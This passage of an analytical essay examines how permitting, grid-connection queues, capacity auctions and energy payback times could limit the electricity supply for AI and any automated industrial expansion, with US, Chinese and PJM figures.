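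Opponents can also sue after an agency approves a project. The Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours faster permitting, studied appeals court cases from 2013 to 2022. Agencies won about 80% of them, but the cases ended an average of 4.2 years after the agency published its review. AI could help agencies write reviews with fewer legal weaknesses, but investors can still abandon a project during a lawsuit, even if the agency eventually wins.

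Courts and Congress could save more of this time than software could. In May 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer more to agencies on what a review must cover. That December the House passed the SPEED Act, which would cut the usual deadline for suing from six years to 150 days. Senate Democrats, who wanted protection for permits already granted, suspended talks the same month after the government halted five offshore wind farms. In 2026 the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *Grid Connection and Congestion Management* also proposed deadlines for grid connection, but these depended on Congress passing a bill.

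### Local consent and transmission lines

Local officials can refuse to permit a project. *Generator Interconnection Interim Progress Report* (Campbell, Gramlich and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that developers cancelled at least 30% of large wind and solar projects during siting between 2018 and 2023, largely because of community opposition and local rules. AI could compare zoning rules across thousands of counties and steer developers towards those more likely to approve their projects. If that cut the cancellation rate from 30% to 20%, about 14% more projects would get through siting, even if officials worked no faster.

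Transmission lines are harder because one refusal can block the whole route. The developers of SunZia, a 550-mile line from New Mexico to Arizona, applied to cross federal land in 2008 and received final approval in 2023. They had to change the route after a dispute with the military over a missile range, and New Mexico's regulators rejected an earlier application. The line will serve a 3,650-megawatt wind farm due to open in 2026, about three years after construction began. Software could have drawn the alternative routes in a day, but the military and the state would still have had to agree to one.

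### Why the connection queue is slow

Before a plant joins the grid, engineers simulate how its power will flow and check whether any line would overload. For a single line, the calculation is roughly:

flow on the line = existing flow + (share₁ × output₁) + (share₂ × output₂) + …

Each share is the fraction of a new plant's power that would use that line. Suppose a line can carry 500 megawatts and already carries 430 at peak. Plant A would produce 100 megawatts and send 40% of it down the line, and plant B would produce 200 megawatts and send 30%. The flow would rise to 530 megawatts, so the line would need an upgrade. If plant A's developer withdraws, the flow would be only 490 megawatts and plant B would no longer need the upgrade. Engineers have to repeat this calculation for thousands of lines, and then again for the failure of each important line or plant.

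Each withdrawal can therefore change what the remaining projects pay, and withdrawals are common. By the end of 2025, developers had withdrawn 75% of the capacity they applied to connect between 2000 and 2020 and brought only 13% into operation, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory figures reported by the American Public Power Association. More than 40% withdraw even after signing a connection agreement. If three projects share the cost of an upgrade and each independently has a 40% chance of dropping out, the chance that all three stay is about 22%.

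Many developers apply just to find out what connection would cost. In the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in 14 states, 122 projects totalling 28 gigawatts withdrew after seeing their first cost estimates (Interconnection.fyi's *GridTracker Update*).

The median time from application to a signed grid connection agreement was well over three years in 2025. Plants that started operating that year had waited a median of 5.9 years, up from 5.1 in 2024, according to Interconnection.fyi, which tracks the queues. Most of them applied before recent reforms, so this figure will be slow to show improvement. The time unsuccessful projects spend in the queue before leaving is an earlier sign. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) reports that its median fell from 35 months in 2025 to 21 in the first half of 2026.

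Much of this improvement probably comes from rule changes. In 2023 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates most American grid operators, told them to study projects in groups, demand larger deposits and penalise late withdrawals. S&P Global (2026) reports that California's queue has since fallen from 363 to 182 gigawatts.

### What software has sped up

Grid operators have some striking before-and-after results, though several come from conventional automation more than from recent AI:

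| Grid operator | Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| MISO | Study of one large group of projects | Nearly 2 years | 10 days |
| SPP | Building the starting model of the grid | 12 weeks | 2 weeks |
| SPP | Taking in one application | 10 hours | 5 hours |
| PJM | Reviewing application documents | Not published | Still being evaluated |

MISO runs the grid in much of the central United States. David Rosner, a FERC commissioner, told grid operators in March 2025 that its software had reproduced the two-year study with largely similar results. A question-and-answer document from ESIG (2025), an association of grid engineers, reports a 99.2% match with earlier analysis. If a five-year wait included two years of such work, the software could cut the wait to about three years.

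So far that hasn't happened. The software reproduced a finished study, so no developer could withdraw or change plans halfway through. MISO has since used it for the first phase of live studies, but in spring 2026 it postponed three groups of projects again (RTO Insider's *MISO Pushes Interconnection Queue Timelines Back Again* (2026)). Campbell and colleagues see no strong evidence yet that connection has become faster anywhere in the country, although they credit automation with helping SPP clear its backlog.

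SPP's latest group had 345 applications, so saving five hours on each frees about a year of one employee's working time. The faster grid model cuts ten weeks from a process that takes about 18 months.

PJM uses HyperQ, an AI tool from Google's Tapestry project, to find the parts of an application that need a closer look. PJM expects to take one to two years to study its newest group of applications, 715 projects with 201.5 gigawatts of capacity (PJM's *Over 700 New Generation Projects Accepted Into First Cycle*, 2026). But another 51 gigawatts already have signed connection agreements, and PJM says many of those projects are stalled by state permits and equipment backlogs or aren't being built. It connected only about 2.1 gigawatts in 2025 (Energy-Storage.news' *PJM awards interconnection agreements to 23 BESS resources*). At that rate, connecting the 51 gigawatts would take about 24 years,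 even if every future study were instant.

AI may help more by finding ways to avoid construction. California uses automatic systems that cut a plant's output or take other action when a line fails, so the grid can safely carry more power the rest of the time. Campbell and colleagues report that this has made room for about 21 gigawatts. Software that tested thousands of such fixes could save years of building, but the companies that own the lines would have to accept the fixes.

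Better planning could also remove the guesswork. From 2027 SPP will choose locations for new plants in advance, plan the upgrades itself and charge developers a fixed fee per megawatt. It expects to go from application to signed agreement in 180 days, compared with at least a year now. It had not set the fee as of spring 2026, and a high fee could drive developers away.

### Is delivery the real shortage?

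Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) argues that America has enough electricity for AI but can't get it to the data centres. Grid operators build for peaks that last a few hours a year, and in Texas 42% of capacity sat unused for half of 2024. The article therefore treats arguments over gas, solar and nuclear as a distraction, since a working market would choose among them if new plants could connect.

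It proposes that grid operators auction places in small, fast-tracked groups, because developers know things that officials scoring applications don't, such as whether neighbours oppose a project. It also proposes letting new plants connect before grid upgrades are finished if they agree to switch off when lines are full. Texas already connects plants this way, but elsewhere developers have requested full service for 87% of the capacity in the queues, partly because plants without it lose payments for being available at peak times.

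The third change would give data centres the same deal. The article cites a study that found the grid could serve 76 gigawatts of new demand if those users disconnected for 22 hours a year. The one-gigawatt data centre discussed earlier has equipment costing $8 billion a year, so 22 idle hours would waste about $20 million. If customers could tolerate the pauses, idling would be much cheaper than building a four-hour battery to cover the gaps, which would cost about $1.3 billion.

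CSIS, by contrast, argues that the country has effectively no spare capacity, so each new gigawatt of data centres needs a matching gigawatt of firm supply in the same region. The two views differ mostly over which hours count. There is plenty of spare power on an ordinary night but very little on the hottest afternoon. A data centre that can pause when power is scarce therefore faces mainly a shortage of delivery, while one that can't pause also faces a shortage of generation.

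Flexibility can also accommodate only a limited amount of new demand. CSIS cites an estimate that more than 80 gigawatts of data centres could open by 2030, which would already exceed the 76 gigawatts. The 76-gigawatt figure also compares supply with demand across whole regions, so it doesn't show that local lines could carry the power. The proposals look like a good way to get through the next few years, but a longer boom would still need many new plants.

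### Rules for large users

Regulators are moving towards similar deals for data centres, though the rules were unfinished in the second half of 2026. In June, FERC ordered grid operators to defend or change their rules for connecting large users (ACORE's *Interconnection Barriers Continue and Fundamental Reforms are Needed* (2026)). The law firm Day Pitney summarised the operators' plans in July. PJM intended to propose emergency purchases of new capacity and terms for serving customers when supply runs short. MISO planned to study large users in parallel. New York was aiming for March 2027, and New England expected detailed rules that year for large users who bring their own generation.

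SPP is further ahead, with rules that FERC approved in January 2026 for studying a data centre and a nearby power plant together, outside the main queue. The plant may produce only as much as the data centre needs, and its connection agreement ends after five years unless it applies through the normal process. Under a MISO proposal, a plant that sends no power to the wider grid could get an agreement in months. These arrangements shorten the wait mainly because engineers have less to study.

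### Cheaper objections

AI can write objections as easily as applications. In Britain, a service called Objector charges £45 to find grounds for opposing a planning application and draft the letter. Lawyers there have seen AI-written objections that cite nonexistent legal cases, which officials then have to check.

In Southern California, opponents of rules to phase out gas heaters sent more than 20,000 comments in 2025 through a platform that uses AI. When officials contacted a sample of the supposed senders, some knew nothing about the comments. The board rejected the rules, though it is unclear how much the comments influenced its decision.

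These cases show that objections are getting easier to produce, but there is no good evidence yet that AI has delayed a power plant. Twenty thousand similar letters may not slow a federal agency much, because it can use AI to group them and answer each point once. A well-researched lawsuit is a bigger threat to a project. If AI lets a small local group notice that a 2,000-page review is missing a bird survey, more projects could end up in court for years. The agency could use the same software to find the gap first, so a short deadline for suing would matter more as both sides get better at this.

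Cheaper applications could also lengthen the queue for grid connection, as they could the queue at the NRC, so grid operators may need to require even larger deposits to discourage speculative requests.

### China and the United States

Official figures for 2025 show an enormous difference in how much the two countries build:

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| New capacity, all sources | 543 GW | 53 GW |
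| New solar | 315 GW | 27 GW |
| New wind | 119 GW | Under 6 GW |
| Growth in total capacity | 16% | About 4% |
| Growth in electricity use | 5%, or about 490 TWh | 2–3%, or about 100 TWh |

The Chinese total comes from The Star's *China added record wind and solar power in 2025, data shows* (2026), and the American one from EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). The American total excludes rooftop solar, which the Chinese total includes, but it includes 15 gigawatts of batteries. Adjusting for these differences would not change the comparison much. The gap is also not limited to solar, since China's thermal capacity, mostly coal, grew by 6%, or about 85 gigawatts, to just over 1,500 gigawatts (Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 5 February 2026* (2026)).

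Demand growth explains a large part of the gap. S&P Global's *China's 2025 power consumption tops 10 trillion kWh for first time* (2026) reports that China used 10,368 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. China's yearly increase in demand was about five times America's, but it added ten times as much capacity, which leaves a factor of two unexplained. The unexplained factor may be larger, because American demand would have grown faster if data centres had not been waiting for power.

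Finance and industry probably account for much of the rest. State-owned companies build most of China's large plants and its grid, often with loans from state banks, and can accept low returns. Chinese factories make most of the world's solar panels. Developers also hurried to finish solar projects before less generous pricing rules began in June 2025. Some of the new capacity is lightly used, since wind and solar make up 47% of China's capacity but only 22% of its output (Xinhua's *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025* (2026)).

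American companies know how to build almost everything that China built in 2025, so AI that only improved designs would close little of the gap between the two countries. But the countries differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show how much of the gap comes from permits and grid connection.

Texas and PJM make a fairer comparison. Developers planned to add about 17 gigawatts of solar and 13 gigawatts of batteries in Texas in 2026, according to EIA. PJM, whose peak demand is nearly twice as high, connected about 2 gigawatts of new plants in 2025. Texas has more sun, more open land and faster-growing demand, and some of its planned projects will be delayed. But developers in both places can buy the same equipment and software and borrow at similar rates. Texas also lets plants connect before all grid upgrades are finished. AI could not make that possible in PJM without a change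 in the rules.

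## How fast could cheap energy and automated industry expand each other?

Robots can't yet do most of the work needed to build a power plant, from mining the ore to laying the cables. If AI and robots could do all of it, and governments let them, robots could make solar panels, the panels could power more factories, and the factories could make more robots. This could lead to an industrial explosion, in which physical output grows very fast because automated industry can build more of itself without human labour. A shortage of workers would no longer limit growth, but energy still would, because building energy equipment takes energy.

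### Energy payback time

A power source's energy payback time is how long it takes to produce the energy used to build it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and install, and produces 10 megajoules a day, its payback time is ten days. Suppose its owner uses all of that energy to make more panels. Every day, the panels supply a tenth of the energy needed to duplicate themselves, so their number can grow by at most 10% a day, however cheap materials and robots are. In general:

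maximum growth rate = 1 ÷ energy payback time

New panels help make more panels as soon as they start working, so the shortest possible doubling time is about 69% of the payback time, or seven days in this example. If half the energy goes to other uses, doubling takes twice as long.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) and a related series of technical posts estimate how fast a fully automated American economy could grow. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, calculates an energy payback time of 1.57 years for an economy that runs on today's solar technology, including the energy that suppliers use. Energy supply then can't grow faster than 1 ÷ 1.57, or 0.64 a year, so it would take at least 13 months to double.

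Energy researchers also use energy return on energy invested (EROI), which for a panel is roughly its lifetime divided by its payback time. A high EROI leaves more energy for other uses, but a short payback time allows faster growth. A panel with a 25-year lifetime and a one-year payback time has an EROI of 25. A flimsy panel with a 100-day lifetime and a ten-day payback time has an EROI of only 10, but a supply of flimsy panels could double in a week, while the 25-year panels would need eight months.

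### Why solar panels can fuel growth when coal can't

Economists disagree about whether energy drives growth or merely permits it. Lemoine (2025) argues in *Climbing the Energy Ladder* that the answer depends on how people obtain the energy. Coal mines need miners and machines for as long as they operate. If a country doubles its mines but not its workers, it won't get twice as much coal. In Lemoine's model, coal lets output keep up with population, but output per person stays flat unless technology improves.

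Oil and gas wells need little labour once a crew has drilled them, but companies have to keep finding new deposits. Solar panels also run for years with little labour, and factories can make as many as they have inputs for. If those factories can use energy or robots in place of workers, energy supply can grow out of its own output:

growth in energy supply = share of energy reinvested ÷ payback time − share of panels that wear out each year

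If panels take two years to generate the energy used to make them, owners reinvest 20% of the energy produced, and 4% of panels wear out each year, supply grows by 20% ÷ 2 − 4% = 6% a year. If the owners reinvest less than 8%, supply shrinks.

Lemoine expresses the condition for growth as an EROI, but he defines it over a short period instead of a panel's lifetime:

EROI = 1 + yearly increase in energy supply ÷ energy invested that year

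In the example, an economy with 100 units of energy invests 20 and gains 6, so its EROI is 1.3. To keep energy per person from falling, EROI has to exceed 1 plus the rate of population growth, or 1.01 if the population grows by 1% a year. For energy per person to grow, EROI must be higher still. In some of Lemoine's simulations, though, output per person falls even while EROI is above this threshold.

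Lemoine finds that sufficiently productive solar panels could fuel growth without any new inventions in two cases. Either energy can largely replace the other inputs in panel factories, or robots make both the panels and more robots. But in his simulation of the first case, output per person rises by only 0.2 to 0.3% a year, because people still make everything except the energy. If energy accounts for 5% of the cost of other goods and labour for 60%, then increasing energy per person by 10% a year raises output per person by less than 0.8% a year in his model. Abundant energy therefore can't cause an industrial explosion unless robots also take over the rest of production.

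### An economy that builds itself

Binder assumes that robots have replaced human workers. He uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to predict American steel needs in 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. The US government's 2017 tables cover about 400 industries, and companion tables list the buildings and machines each industry owns.

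Binder replaced the workers in these tables with robots and computer chips but otherwise kept the production methods of 2017. The mathematician John von Neumann had worked out how to find the fastest rate at which a set of industries can all grow together if they reinvest everything they make. A simplified economy with only power plants and machine factories shows how this works. Suppose the power plants have an energy payback time of one year, and the factories need six months to make enough machines to duplicate themselves. To grow, the factories have to make machines for new factories and for the power plants that will run them, so the two times add up:

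maximum growth rate = 1 ÷ (1 + 0.5) = 0.67 a year

That is slower than either limit alone would allow. If energy were free, the factories would be the only limit, and the rate would rise to 2 a year.

Binder's results for the real economy follow the same pattern:

| | Current energy sources | All-electric, with solar power |
|---|---|---|
| Payback time, electricity | 30 days | 1.57 years |
| Payback time, oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
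| Payback time, machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Payback time, iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Maximum growth of the whole economy | 1.15 a year | 0.48 a year |
| Fastest doubling time | 7 months | 17 months |

With current energy sources, free energy would raise the maximum growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, because the economy would still have to make its steel and machine tools. In the solar economy, energy alone limits growth to 0.64 a year, and everything else lowers that only to 0.48. Cheaper and quicker energy would therefore help a solar-powered industrial explosion much more than a fossil-fuelled one.

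Binder's main estimate is that output could double roughly every year, or every 20 months if people consumed half of it. He finds that the cost of robots matters less than consumption. By his calculation, a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of labour at $30 an hour pays for itself in six weeks, and even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would barely slow growth.

### What delays do to growth

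The rates in the table also leave out the time between starting to build something and using it. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, from Binder's series, gives a simple formula for this:

growth rate = growth rate without delays × e^(−growth rate × delay)

The growth rate appears on both sides, so it takes some trial and error to solve. For an economy that could grow at 1.15 a year without delays, the results are:

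| Delay before new equipment works | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.15 a year | 7 months |
| 6 months | 0.78 a year | 11 months |
| 2 years | 0.46 a year | 18 months |
| 5 years | 0.28 a year | 2.5 years |

In his fast scenario, Binder assumes that AI removes all regulatory delays and that robots match the fastest construction times on record. He also counts only the time needed to build equipment such as turbines and transformers, not the time spent waiting in order backlogs. That is reasonable for an economy that has already expanded its turbine factories, but not before then. American power projects currently lose much of their time to these delays.

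### The first doubling

Today's economy makes mostly consumer goods and services, so it would have to expand its machine-building industries before it could grow at these speeds. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* models this change, and Binder estimates that electricity output would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Machinery and metals output could double within months because those industries start small. Electricity would take longer because the industry is already large and its plants need a lot of equipment.

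The estimated doubling time depends less on the investment rate than one might expect. If the economy invests half its output and new equipment takes six months to start working, electricity doubles in 4.3 years. If it invests only 30% and equipment takes a year, the first doubling takes 6.7 years. In a simpler version of the model, investors put 13% of national income into automated industry each year, and the whole economy doubles in about five years. If they invest only 0.1%, it still doubles in about twelve years, because automated industry grows so fast on its own.

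A first doubling in four years would not be much faster than the recent growth of China's generating capacity. That capacity grew by 16% in 2025, with human workers, and would double in under five years at the same rate. China's electricity output grew much more slowly, since solar panels produce only part of the time. The second doubling, in two years, would require growth of about 41% a year, far more than any large country has managed.

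The weakest part of this estimate is the model's assumption that a planner sets investment in every industry and knows that growth will continue. Real companies don't know that. Shale drillers hesitated during the Iran war because they expected oil prices to fall, and turbine makers are wary because their orders collapsed in the early 2000s. If investors doubt that full automation has arrived, the first doubling could take much longer than four years, even without physical constraints.

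### Davidson and Hadshar's three stages

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar reached a similar starting speed by a different route, in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). They call it a rough research note. They expect physical work to speed up later than AI research does, because robots take longer to build than software takes to copy, and they divide the process into three stages:

| Stage | What happens | Estimated speed |
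|---|---|---|
| AI-directed human labour | AI guides workers and reorganises companies | Output rises about tenfold, once |
| Autonomous robot factories | Robots replace workers and build more robots | Doubles in about a year at first |
| Nanotechnology | Very small machines build larger ones | Doubles in days or weeks |

In a forum version of the note, they suggest that the first stage could take only a few years. They get the tenfold figure by multiplying a twofold gain from better workers, a threefold gain from better-run companies and a twofold gain from office workers moving into manual jobs. That figure is probably much too high. In the data Binder uses, the best tenth of factories get about 50% more from their inputs than the average factory, and he thinks AI could close only about a third of the gap between good and bad factories. Even with perfect instructions, workers would still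 need steel and power, and in Binder's model electricity alone takes four years to double.

The estimate for robot factories has better support. In 2022, American manufacturers produced value equal to about half their physical capital, so they could in principle duplicate that capital in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI could shorten this to a year or less. As a check, they estimate how soon a $100,000 robot would earn back its cost, and again get about a year after allowing for new factories. In their appendix, however, they conclude that the first doublings would probably take "a few years", which is less precise than their headline figure. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years.

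They expect growth to accelerate as robots get cheaper. If production follows the learning rates of other industries, the number of robots would double one to five times before the growth rate doubled. They base their figure of days or weeks for the last stage on biology. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. This shows that physics allows complicated things to copy themselves quickly, but not that anyone can design machines that copy themselves that quickly and also build power stations.

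### Solar power that doubles in weeks

Binder also asked how fast energy supply could grow if equipment were designed for that purpose. Today's panels contain a lot of material to make them last for decades. This would be wasteful in an economy that doubles every few months, because newer panels would soon vastly outnumber the old ones. With help from the AI model Claude, he designed a solar power system that lasts only a year.

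The panel is a plastic film less than a tenth of a millimetre thick, which a machine rolls out over the ground and fastens with steel staples. It contains two layers of perovskite, a crystal that absorbs light so well that the layers together need to be only a thousandth of a millimetre thick. A square metre takes about 4 megajoules to make and delivers 40 watts on average, so the panel alone takes little more than a day to generate the energy used to make it. With batteries for the night and a 1,000-kilometre power line, the whole system takes about ten days. Nearly two-thirds of the energy used to build the system goes into cables, converters and power lines.

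Binder then added costs that a simple payback time leaves out:

| What the estimate includes | Maximum growth per year | Fastest doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Energy to make and install the equipment | 35 | 7 days |
| Also the time to process materials and install equipment | 29 | 9 days |
| Energy for the equipment and for the factories that make it, without delays | 20 | 13 days |
| Equipment, factories and the time to build both | 16 | 16 days |

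The energy used to build factories matters more when the economy grows very quickly. A cell for smelting aluminium takes 2.6 million megajoules to build, while the metal it makes in a year takes about 62 million. Over decades of use, the energy used to build the cell would be negligible. But if the economy doubles every two weeks, most cells are only a few weeks old, so the energy used to build them is a large part of the total. Binder finds that energy supply could double in about a month even if materials spent twelve days in transit between steps.

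### Which parts are physics?

A system that grows on its own energy cannot grow faster than one divided by its energy payback time, because energy is conserved. Chemistry also sets a minimum energy for turning ore into metal. The best steel and aluminium plants already use only about twice that minimum, and decades of engineering have barely improved on this. If factories reached the minimum for every material, the payback time of Binder's system would fall from ten days to about three. Night also delays growth, because a solar field finished at sunset produces nothing until morning.

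The short-lived panel is an engineering assumption. Laboratory cells with two perovskite layers have converted 28% of sunlight into electricity, but nobody makes them at scale, and Binder needs them to last a year outdoors. Researchers have tested one catalyst in his batteries for only hundreds of hours. Claude estimated the size of the factories, and most are lighter than today's equivalents. Even with today's factory equipment, the system could double in 32 days, ignoring delays.

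The most doubtful assumptions concern organisation. Binder assumes that robots are plentiful, parts arrive when they are needed and nobody has to wait for permission. If new equipment took two years to start working, the delay formula implies that an economy capable of growing at a rate of 20 per year would grow at only about 1.35 and double every six months. An economy capable of 1.15 per year would double every 18 months. The delay would therefore reduce the short-lived solar system's speed advantage from 17 times to only three times. Shortening delays may do more for growth than improving the panels.

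### Unautomated tasks and complex supply chains

Robots may never learn some jobs, or people may not let them do them. Binder replies that if people still have to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 can do it, so output can grow 20-fold before labour runs short. This is Amdahl's law again, and the arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the freed workers can do the remaining task. Accountants, for example, would need years of training if that task were repairing high-voltage lines. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* supports Binder's broader point that partial automation could cause a surge in growth, especially if it happens within ten years.

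Supply chains are a more serious problem. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* argued that cutting-edge chips could be the main bottleneck, because chipmaking is extremely complex and new factories take a long time to build. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, so the economy could compensate for long lead times by expanding chip factories more. He acknowledged that his data might hide the problem by grouping chipmaking into a larger industry.

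The same could be true of many other products. A table of 400 industries treats all of an industry's products as interchangeable, so a shortage of single-crystal turbine blades or transformer steel would not show up. The solar design avoids turbines, but it still needs robots and chips, and Binder thinks complex machinery could limit growth more than energy does. To test this, someone would have to trace a few products, such as a robot's motor or a power converter, through every supplier and find out how long each would take to double its output.

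### Metals and oil

Miners have used up much of the richest copper ore. The average ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% today. Binder's estimates imply that mines would need twice as much equipment per tonne of copper in an economy five times as large as today's, and 3.3 times as much in one ten times as large. But mining makes up only about 1% of total output, and aluminium can replace copper in most wiring. Binder finds that poorer ores would lower the maximum growth rate by only about 0.02 a year.

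Oil is a tighter limit. Doubling the world's stock of buildings and machines with today's methods would take 700 billion to 1,000 billion of the about 1,500 billion barrels that remain recoverable, and a fivefold expansion would take more than all of them. Natural gas would last longer, but burning it all would cause severe climate change, so Binder expects a growing economy to electrify. Switching to solar power cuts the maximum growth rate from 1.15 to 0.48 a year, far more than poorer metal ores would.

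His short-lived panels also need caesium, a rare metal. Known reserves would run out once the system produced about three times as much energy as the world now uses, and engineers would then need a different perovskite recipe.

### Regulation and demand

Binder expects regulation to slow an industrial explosion but not to stop it, because if one country banned automated factories, another could allow them and become far richer and better armed. According to Forethought, which interviewed him, his estimate of roughly annual doubling holds even with heavy regulation. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the delay formula, which gives a doubling time of 2.5 years if new equipment takes five years to start working. His argument about competition is stronger, but competition hasn't led most countries to build nuclear plants quickly. Governments might act differently for the much larger gains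 from automated industry, but production data can't support this guess about politics.

Another reader of the first part asked who would buy so much, since people don't need a new car every other day. One reply was that governments could compete in an arms race, which has no natural limit. Binder himself estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. That is a little over three doublings, so there is enough unmet need for the first several years of an industrial explosion. But people without jobs or other income couldn't pay for these goods, so companies would have little reason to build the factories.

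Binder's growth rates are therefore upper limits, not forecasts. Vasco Grilo, who reposted an interview with Binder from Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), thinks Binder has shown that an industrial explosion is possible but has said very little about how likely it is. Binder partly agrees, writing that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, and that they may be right.

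Economists who study automation accept much of the logic. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth, even if machines did no research. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews the arguments for growth of more than 30% a year and concludes that high confidence in it is unwarranted, partly because the models have never been tested at close to such speeds. Input-output tables haven't been either. Leontief's steel forecast covered five years of gradual economic change, whereas Binder's economy could grow more than tenfold in five years.

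### Land and heat

The Earth's land area would soon limit growth this fast. The world uses energy at an average rate of about 20 terawatts. At 40 watts per square metre, Binder's panels would need 500,000 square kilometres to supply that, about the area of Spain. Covering all the land on Earth would supply about 6,000 terawatts, or 300 times current use, which is about eight doublings. Energy supply would reach that level in under 12 years if it doubled every 17 months, or in little more than four months if it doubled every 16 days. People would presumably object long before the panels reached farmland.

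Nuclear and fossil energy need less land but add heat to the planet, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. The heat that the Earth radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so a 1% rise, or about 3°C, makes it radiate about 4% more. The Earth absorbs roughly 6,000 times as much energy from the sun as people use, so energy use would have to grow about 240-fold to warm the planet by 3°C through waste heat alone, which also takes about eight doublings. Solar panels mostly capture sunlight that the Earth would have absorbed anyway, although dark panels on pale desert absorb more than the sand did.

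Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, use a more extreme threshold, the point at which waste heat would bring the planet to 100°C. They show that the time to reach any such limit is roughly a constant divided by the growth rate. For boiling, the constant is about 10:

| Growth in energy use per year | Years until 3°C of extra warming | Years until boiling |
|---|---|---|
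| 2% | 275 | 500 |
| 15% | 37 | 67 |
| 48% | 11 | 21 |

The 15% is Nachtrieb and Smith's estimate of how fast AI's electricity use has grown recently, which they extend for decades and apply to all energy. Smith works for the rocket company Blue Origin, which would benefit if industry moved into space, as the pair suggest it eventually must. The physicist Tom Murphy made a similar calculation with historical growth rates and got just over 400 years. UC San Diego Today's *Outer Limits Diminishing Resources* reports that he wanted to show that such growth has to stop, not to predict boiling oceans. Nachtrieb and Smith expect that if energy supply fell behind demand, higher electricity prices would make AI less profitable and slow its growth.

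## Would new supply arrive in time to prevent scarcity rents?

New supply has not arrived in time so far, at least in PJM, the grid operator that serves 13 states and the District of Columbia. Prices there have been extremely high for four auctions in a row, and developers have added almost no supply in response.

### The July 2026 auction

In a capacity auction, a grid operator pays plants in advance to be available in a future year. PJM forecasts peak demand, adds a reserve and decides how much it would pay for each possible amount of capacity, offering more when reserves are low. It then accepts bids from power-plant owners, starting with the cheapest, until the bid price reaches the most it will pay for that amount. Every accepted plant gets the same price, on top of what it earns from selling electricity. Customers pay for both through their bills.

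PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) gives these results, in dollars per megawatt of capacity per day:

| Year starting in June | Price | Total charges | Reserve bought | Reserve target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $29 | $2.2 billion | 21.7% | 17.7% |
| 2025 | $270 | $14.7 billion | 18.6% | 17.8% |
| 2026 | $329 | $16.1 billion | 18.9% | 18.6% |
| 2027 | $333 | $16.4 billion | 14.4% | 20.0% |
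| 2028 | $325 | $16.4 billion | 14.4% | 20.0% |

PJM's last three capacity prices all hit a temporary cap. In July 2026, PJM was 6,831 megawatts short of its requirement, slightly more than the year before. It will therefore have less spare capacity if plants fail on a very hot or cold day, though blackouts are not certain. New plants and upgrades provided only 525 megawatts, or 0.4% of the capacity PJM bought. Julia Hoos of the consultancy Aurora Energy concluded that the system "doesn't work to bring online new capacity" (Howland (2026), in *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows*).

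PJM also calculated that without the cap, the price would have been 71% higher, at $555, and buyers would have paid $13.3 billion more for an extra 77 megawatts. That is a supply elasticity of less than 0.001 over the roughly two years between the auction and the start of the delivery year. Owners might have bid differently without a cap, but few could have built a plant in that time.

*An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report for New Jersey's utility regulator, explains why supply responds so slowly. Gas projects in PJM took an average of 7.4 years to get from application to grid connection agreement. PJM's capacity auction also guarantees a price for only one year, while investors need many years to recover the cost of a plant. Investors don't know how much data-centre demand will appear, or what the auction rules will be by the time their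 plant opens.

### Who gets the money?

Almost all of the $16.4 billion will go to the owners of existing plants. New and upgraded plants will get only about $62 million. Gas plants make up 46% of the capacity committed for 2028, nuclear plants 20% and coal plants 18%. At $325 per megawatt-day, a one-gigawatt nuclear plant that PJM credits with 95% of its capacity earns about $113 million a year from the auction. At the 2024 price, it would have earned $10 million.

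Only part of this is scarcity rent, because some old plants would close without a capacity payment. In the seven auctions before prices jumped, total charges averaged about $6 billion. If that was enough to keep existing plants open, about $10 billion of the latest total is rent. The estimate is rough because operating costs have risen and one large utility stayed out of some earlier auctions. Customers don't pay the full amount in cash, because some utilities own their plants or bought capacity earlier under private contracts.

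Joseph Bowring, who runs the company that monitors PJM's markets, attributes $29.4 billion (46%) of the $63.6 billion in charges over the last four auctions to data centres, according to the trade publication Utility Dive. To estimate their effect, his company recalculates each auction without them. In the auction for 2026, for example, Lahvis and colleagues report that large new users raised total charges by 82% but the amount of capacity bought by only 0.7%.

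Everyone pays the higher price, so households and other businesses cover most of that $29.4 billion. Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies promised at the White House in March 2026 to protect consumers from such increases, but Bowring says they can't keep that promise under PJM's current rules. He wants data centres to bring their own power plants or buy capacity in a separate auction.

Capacity charges are only part of the cost of power. PJM's total wholesale costs rose by 46% to $56.7 billion in the first part of 2026, and the market monitor attributed 9% of that total to data centres (Howland, 2026, *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs*).

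### Did PJM miscount its power plants?

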